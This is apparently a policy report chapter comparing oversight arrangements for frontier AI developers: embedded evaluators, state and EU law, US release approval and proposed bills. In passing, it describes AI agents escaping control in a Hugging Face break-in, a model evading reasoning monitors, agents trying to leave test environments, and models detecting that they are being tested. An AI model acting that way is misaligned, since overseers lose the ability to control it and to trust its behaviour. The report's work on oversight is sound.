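The table applies the four conditions for a binding requirement to each arrangement. The last column rates the evidence that the institution, rather than better technology or some other change, reduced harm.

| Arrangement | Test fixed in advance | Company carries the burden of proof | Independent power to refuse | Cost of going ahead regardless | Evidence that it reduced harm |
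|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new audits | Yes, numerical limits | No | Regulator can close a plant | High for the worst polluters | Strong for honesty, fair for pollution |
| California's inspections | Mostly, in written rules | No | Inspectors can order changes | Fines | Moderate |
| Offshore safety cases | Partly | Yes | Yes | Operating is illegal | Weak |
| Drug approval | Yes, in the trial plan | Yes | Yes | Selling is illegal | Good for removing useless drugs, disputed overall |
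| Resident inspectors and bank examiners | Partly | Partly | Yes, but agencies hesitate | Fines or closure | Fair for banks, weak for nuclear plants |
| Boiler insurance | Yes, once codes existed | Partly | Yes, if the law requires a certificate | Loss of cover or certificate | Weak |
| Delegated aircraft certification | Yes, but with a wrong assumption | On paper | Weak in practice | Very high, but mostly after the crashes | Unclear |

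Drug approval best meets the four conditions, but the strongest experimental evidence is for Gujarat's audits, which put no burden of proof on the plants. A requirement can be binding without doing much good, for example if it tests for the wrong thing. The experiments measured common events, such as injuries and excess pollution. No experiment of a practical size could show that an institution makes a rare catastrophe less likely.

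Energy Voice reports that North Sea leaks fell from more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011. Oil production there peaked in 1999, so there was also less oil and gas to leak. In Gujarat, both groups of plants had access to the same technology during the same two years, but only one group had the new auditors, so better technology cannot explain the difference between them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

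An inspector can calculate how close a boiler is to bursting, but nobody has a similar formula for how close an AI model is to a catastrophic failure. The stress in a thin cylindrical shell is the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. A boiler at 10 atmospheres with a radius of one metre and a wall one centimetre thick has a stress of about 1,000 atmospheres. If its steel breaks at 4,000 atmospheres, the boiler has a safety factor of four.

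Drug regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, because a trial can show that it is effective. AI developers can use trials in the same way for common harms, such as bad medical advice, but trials are much less useful for rare catastrophes or for models that can detect that they are being tested. The burden of proof matters more when understanding is poor, because a regulator that requires applicants to show safety can refuse permission without first having to explain what would go wrong.

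AI also changes much faster than most of these products, some of which, like oil platforms, stay in use for decades. Some of the danger arises before release, so a developer would need permission before training or internal use, and again after major changes. Resident inspectors cope better with rapid change because they can watch the work as it happens, without waiting for the company to apply.

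The small number of frontier developers also makes resident inspectors relatively cheap. Random assignment would be less useful than in Gujarat, though, because 42 audit firms took part there in the first year, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model. If there were only four, each could expect to do about a quarter of any developer's assessments and might still want to stay on good terms with it. A common fund and surprise checks would work even with a single assessor, as long as someone else had the skill to repeat its tests.

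With so few developers, it would also be hard to learn which rules work. Suppose a regulator tried a new rule on three of six developers, chosen at random, and those three then had the three best safety records. That would happen one time in 20 even if the rule did nothing.

Insurance depends on many customers whose losses are mostly independent, but a flaw in one AI model can affect all of its users at once. An insurer also can't lose more than it has. If it has $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, it would bear only 1% of the loss and have far too little reason to prevent it. Insurers could still inspect for the causes of smaller, more frequent losses, such as data breaches.

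Many of these institutions began or grew stronger because of a disaster that the industry survived and could learn from. Some harms from advanced AI might not allow a second attempt. Fines and lawsuits would then come too late to be much use, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage anyway. Offshore law handles this better because operating a platform without an accepted safety case is an offence even if nothing goes wrong. Training a model without permission could be made an offence in the same way.

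The measures that carry over best to AI are therefore resident inspectors, common funding, surprise checks and a duty to get permission first. These would still depend on people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers. A regulator with too few of these specialists would face the same pressure as the FAA to let a company's employees do the checking. It could use the common fund to pay specialists enough to leave the developers, and give them the access of a resident inspector, which some embedded assessors at AI companies are starting to get. The cases of Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that the regulator should also decide in advance which findings will stop the work, before anyone knows how much a particular stop will cost.

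## Independent assessors of AI developers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. These embedded assessors are the closest thing AI has to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who work for an agency that can act against the bank, they work for nonprofits and private companies under agreements the developers chose to sign.

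### What an assessor needs

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the company's staff use it, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

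The access an assessor needs depends on the requirement. To check that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the assessor needs a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. To check that models train offline, the assessor needs network settings, logs and permission to attack the barriers. To check that staff pause a run unless they can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, the assessor needs the alert records and interviews with those who were on call.

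Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. European guidance calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its answers. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and has comprehensive information about it. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it creates more security risks and more work.

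An assessor also has to keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass. In 2025 Anthropic's outside evaluators used settings that prevented the company from storing their tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a system Google DeepMind has since tried, in which the company cannot see an evaluator's prompts.

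In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for:

- assessors that the developer does not own, that have no other significant business with it, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
- several assessors for each developer, free to say where they disagree
- publication of methods, findings and terms, with redactions only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety
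- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unwelcome finding
- the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the team has six people, whose access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides what falls within those categories.

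The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

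Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible for a report about how to do AI research faster. A report on whether staff respond to alerts in time should need far fewer redactions.

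METR's access showed that Anthropic's private account of how much AI was speeding up its research was less certain than its public one. Outsiders could not have found this. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

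METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the burden of proof were on the developer, the models would be treated as having crossed it.

METR had reviewed another part of the same risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they probably had much less to reveal than the embedded team did. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an assessor's independence.

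### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The pilots described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls them much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

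OpenAI gave each assessor a different job. Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce is examining how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and sets its own priorities within that run.

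Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful but is not an independent check.

The table compares the three agreements with the clearest published terms.

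| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
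| Other limits on publishing | No veto by the company | Information from staff conversations needs confirmation | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Power to stop a run or release | None known | None known | None known |

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that the team ignored an alert because a deadline was close. Apollo might be able to confirm from the logs that nobody responded, but not why. If OpenAI declined to attest to the reason, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

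Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish what it finds there. OpenAI's rules treat research and internal use as risky stages, so the public will not see Transluce's findings from one of the stages where an outside view would be most useful. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

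EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. An inconclusive result should count against the developer, especially when the developer restricted the evidence, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to treat it that way.

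### Who pays and who can say no

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, so neither assessor faces the worst incentive in Gujarat's old pollution audits, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. Both developers do supply free computing for the work, and OpenAI also provides Transluce with equipment and office space.

Assessors still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI has some reason not to refuse. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor hoping for a second assessment has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer during the first.

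Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the current terms, which limit its control over what METR publishes. The arrangement is still voluntary, though, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending it.

An assessor who finds something alarming can try to persuade people who do have the power to stop work. Transluce must first take a dispute over its access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The assessor can also publish, although OpenAI may ask for a delay. If Apollo published only at the end of its four months, OpenAI could have released several models in the meantime.

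Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Testing specific claims makes it easier to connect a finding to a decision, because a false claim would leave a gap in any safety case that relied on it. The developer would still have to agree beforehand to stop if that happened.

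Some evidence suggests that assessors can influence what a company publishes. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report along the lines of METR's updated review. Correcting a report is a much smaller burden for a developer than delaying a model.

### Levels of audit assurance

The term "independent audit" does not specify how thorough the audit was, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

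Suppose an auditor wants to know how often agents try to leave their test environment. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might read 1,000 transcripts that the developer had selected. But the developer might have left out every escape attempt, and reading more transcripts from the same selection would not reveal them. To guard against deception, the auditor would draw the sample directly from the developer's servers and check that nobody had deleted any records.

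The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the model. A very thorough audit could conclude that a model is dangerous. A requirement based on these levels would therefore need to specify both an audit level, such as AAL-3, and a criterion that the result must meet. Otherwise a company could advertise its audit level as though it were a safety rating.

*Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The autumn agreements partly address this. Transluce's six-week review still looks closer to the bottom of the scale than the top, because OpenAI chooses which models and tests Transluce can see. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, though Anthropic could still withdraw it.

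### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI does not depend on developers for money, and it has some of the world's most experienced testers. Developers have let it test some of their strongest models with the cyber safeguards switched off. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* adds that government institutes have national security information that developers lack. That information can help testers judge which attacks a hostile state might attempt.

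But AISI has no legal power to make developers submit their models for testing. In 2025 Anthropic gave it an early version of a model to test. In September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

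Voluntary testing also makes AISI's record harder to interpret, because a developer has the most reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result. If AISI tested eight of ten new models and found serious problems in two, the share of all ten with serious problems could be from 20% to 40%. A legal duty to submit every frontier model would remove that uncertainty, though AISI would need a further power to block a release.

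The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot provide confident assurance that a system is safe. It sees them as a way to check companies' claims independently and to encourage better safety work. An evaluator can do both without a veto if companies keep cooperating.

### Dependence, capture and a shortage of assessors

Capture means an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. It can happen through friendships and shared assumptions as well as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

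So far METR and Apollo have not behaved like captured assessors. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic was right about its own threshold, and Apollo complained about OpenAI's restrictions within weeks of announcing the pilot. This is encouraging, but neither assessor has yet had to recommend that a developer withdraw a profitable model.

OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on funding and retaliation would do more to protect an assessor who reports bad news. There is no direct evidence that any of these measures works in AI. The best evidence for paying assessors from a common fund, assigning them at random and repeating some of their measurements comes from Gujarat. The autumn agreements include none of these three measures. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support embedded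 assessors, including funding.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If a developer had 20 requirements and each took that long to check once a year, the checks would occupy about 12 people full time. Six such developers would need about 70. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them but also means that two leading developers partly rely on the same small group.

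More assessors will not help much if they cannot compare their results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that methods are inconsistent and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. An assessor who tests only the model can miss what the software around it adds, and testing a complete agent is expensive.

Each assessor with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small organisation that holds several developers' secrets may need defences as strong as the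 developers' own, which would leave less money for assessments.

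## Laws, release approvals and courts

The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI can publish findings, but they have no known power to stop a training run or a release. Only the law can give an outsider that power over a company that objects. California and the European Union now have laws in force for frontier developers. The US government also controls the release of some models, using powers that Congress created for other purposes. Members of Congress have proposed three stronger systems.

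### California's SB 53 and similar state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons for any major change
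- publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days

SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework, fails to make required reports, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much about every 18 hours.

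SB 53 made it illegal for a company to ignore its own safety framework, which had previously been only a promise. But the company still writes the framework, and a vague one is harder to violate. For example, OpenAI would risk a penalty if it promised a 35-second stop and missed it, but a promise to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks exposes it to very little legal risk.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, defends this light approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach. The Carnegie report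 argues that SB 53 is not enough, and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the reporting rules need attention. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. The agents were being tested on hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, but whether the incident met the clause's other conditions is open to dispute.

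Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that California's SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed. That bill required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. From January 2027, New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. Illinois has also adopted a framework like California's, according to *Trust but Verify*.

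### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets European officials order a company to withdraw a model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

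Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Under the code, a developer defines measurable tiers for each major risk, decides in advance how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model.

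The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model could be in use for months before officials have grounds to act.

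The code also leaves developers to write their own acceptance criteria. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the code and SB 53. The framework sets performance levels in advance for tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, but the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An inspector could check whether OpenAI ran the tests, but would struggle to show that its judgement was wrong.

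Other parts of the framework are stricter. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and it records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. A reviewer could use that record much as they would use the scope of a safety case.

European rules have also changed which risks OpenAI covers. The company dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation because the European code requires developers to assess it. The legal duty has not yet led to a test for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has defined no tiers for this risk, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

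The tiers for loss of control are also mostly exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if its impact on long, complex tasks is broadly equal to an expert's and it can "reliably" evade several methods of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI decides whether that is reliable enough to meet the criterion, unless the AI Office challenges its answer.

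### Approval without published criteria

The United States has no federal law specific to frontier models, but since June 2026 its government has decided when some of them can be released to the public. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

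Later in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Sam Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, which were worried about cyberattacks. It was not an order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and violating export controls can be a crime.

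This arrangement meets three of the four conditions for a binding requirement. Officials do not profit from a release and can refuse one. A company that defies an order faces heavy penalties, and in practice it must satisfy the government before it can sell. But outsiders do not know what test a model must pass. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

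A developer cannot design a product to meet a criterion it does not know. If officials hold back its model without stating one, it has to guess whether to improve the safeguards, drop some customers or lobby the officials. Suppose officials approve one company's model and refuse a rival's, even though the rival's scored lower on every test of cyberattack skill. The rival could cite those scores in an appeal if there were a fixed criterion, but otherwise nobody could tell whether the officials had made a mistake or favoured the other company.

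Officials have some reason to keep detailed criteria secret, because publishing them could reveal which attacks officials fear most. They could still fix the criteria in advance and share them in confidence with developers, much as the FDA does with drug companies. An inspector general could later check whether officials had applied them consistently. Until such an arrangement exists, American release approval is binding but a poor engineering constraint.

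It also applied too late in a model's life cycle to prevent that summer's worst incident. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's own test environment, where the list of approved customers had no effect.

In September the White House added a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

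The accord at first had no deadlines. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December each company will set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

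Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a set date. But the auditor has no deadline to finish, and each company chooses its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. A company could meet every deadline without facing any requirement that its models could fail to meet.

### Three proposals in Congress

The three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

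| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What the developer must show | Results of outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standard | Enough to win approval before release | That the model meets safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
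| When | Not tied to a licence | Before release | Before the company's own staff or anyone else uses the model |
| Who can refuse | The government can block a dangerous model | The government can withhold a licence | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Bill introduced | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would write the current practice of approving releases into law, which should make it easier to demand reasons for a refusal. The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model but give them no binding standard to judge it by. Without one, they might hesitate to use the power, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Davis-Besse, or use it unpredictably.

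The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development. Hashim and colleagues think the government could use this provision to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would need an agreed measure, and the dispute over perplexity suggests that one will be hard to find.

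The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. Developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

The proposals have quickly become stronger. In June, a draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the version they introduced in July included audits, incident reports and duties that grew with the size of the developer, but was still meant to avoid a patchwork of state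 rules. Trahan's new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally backing it.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors published an outline of the bill on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that this could help such a bill pass. Congress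 could override a presidential veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Amodei's principles

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed his own outline for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as those at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His three steps were to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, have companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

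Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said legislation should include five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

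These principles overlap a good deal with the SAFE AI Act. One difference is that Amodei's embedded evaluators would come from outside organisations such as METR, while the Act's would work for the government. Government evaluators would have less reason to worry about keeping a developer's goodwill, but the government would have to compete with METR and the companies to hire them.

So far the principles have no legal force. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

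### Ten gaps in Britain's rules

Britain has a respected testing institute but no law on the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, so a developer can stay silent about an incident or go ahead when the institute disagrees with the company's own assessment. The committee's ten gaps fit the four conditions for a binding requirement fairly well:

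- **The test:** nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds.
- **The burden of proof:** developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- **The power to refuse:** officials have no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of companies' claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.
- **The cost of going ahead:** liability and redress are inadequate.

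A rule about release alone would miss the other four gaps: weak controls on training, containment and internal use; no duty to report incidents; too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone; and too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee recommends new rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would resemble ALARP in workplace safety and would cover harms that Parliament had not thought of. Like ALARP, it would be weaker where an industry has little established good practice.

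The government can reject these recommendations, which come from a committee of Parliament. It normally replies within two months, so its answer to the report of 18 November should come around mid-January 2027.

### Standards between the duty and the test

A technical standard turns a general duty into something an inspector can test, as the 125% brake test does for lifts. There is now more law on frontier AI than before, but there are hardly any standards of this kind.

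ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers a company's procedures for managing AI. A company can earn a certificate by having suitable procedures, regardless of how its model behaves. The AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide to identifying and managing risks. OpenAI cites both as influences on its Frontier Governance Framework, but neither sets a numerical threshold that GPT-6.2 Astra would have to meet.

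In Europe a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline. For frontier models there is only the code of practice, which developers may rely on until a European standard exists. A company that follows the code does not get the legal presumption of compliance that a lift maker gets from following a standard.

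The American body best placed to write tests has conflicting duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that helps industry develop voluntary standards and, with companies' agreement, evaluates models for national security risks. The centre is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Britain's Department of Energy had a similar conflict of interest over offshore safety before the Piper Alpha reforms.

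A law might require "adequate monitoring" of models in training without defining "adequate". A standard could define it by having an outside tester stage 20 escapes without warning and requiring the developer to detect each within five minutes. If the developer caught all 20, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitoring system catches at least 86% of such escapes. Showing that it catches at least 99% would take about 300 staged escapes, all of them detected. The people writing the standard would have to choose between those detection rates, decide how inventive the escapes must be, and say which changes to the system require a new test.

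Most people qualified to make those choices work for developers. AISI's proposed practices and the international network's testing guidance are a start because government bodies wrote them, but neither sets pass marks yet.

### Lawsuits, investigators and insurers

Liability applies after harm has occurred. A developer does not have to prove anything in advance, and the person or government suing usually has to show that the developer was at fault. Liability law gives no one the power to refuse a release, although a court can order a developer to change its conduct.

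California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own records could matter most in deciding whether the attack was foreseeable. Its staff had warnings in May and June, though OpenAI can reply that the leaders responsible did not yet understand them. If a court rejected this reply, every developer would have a reason to act on such warnings.

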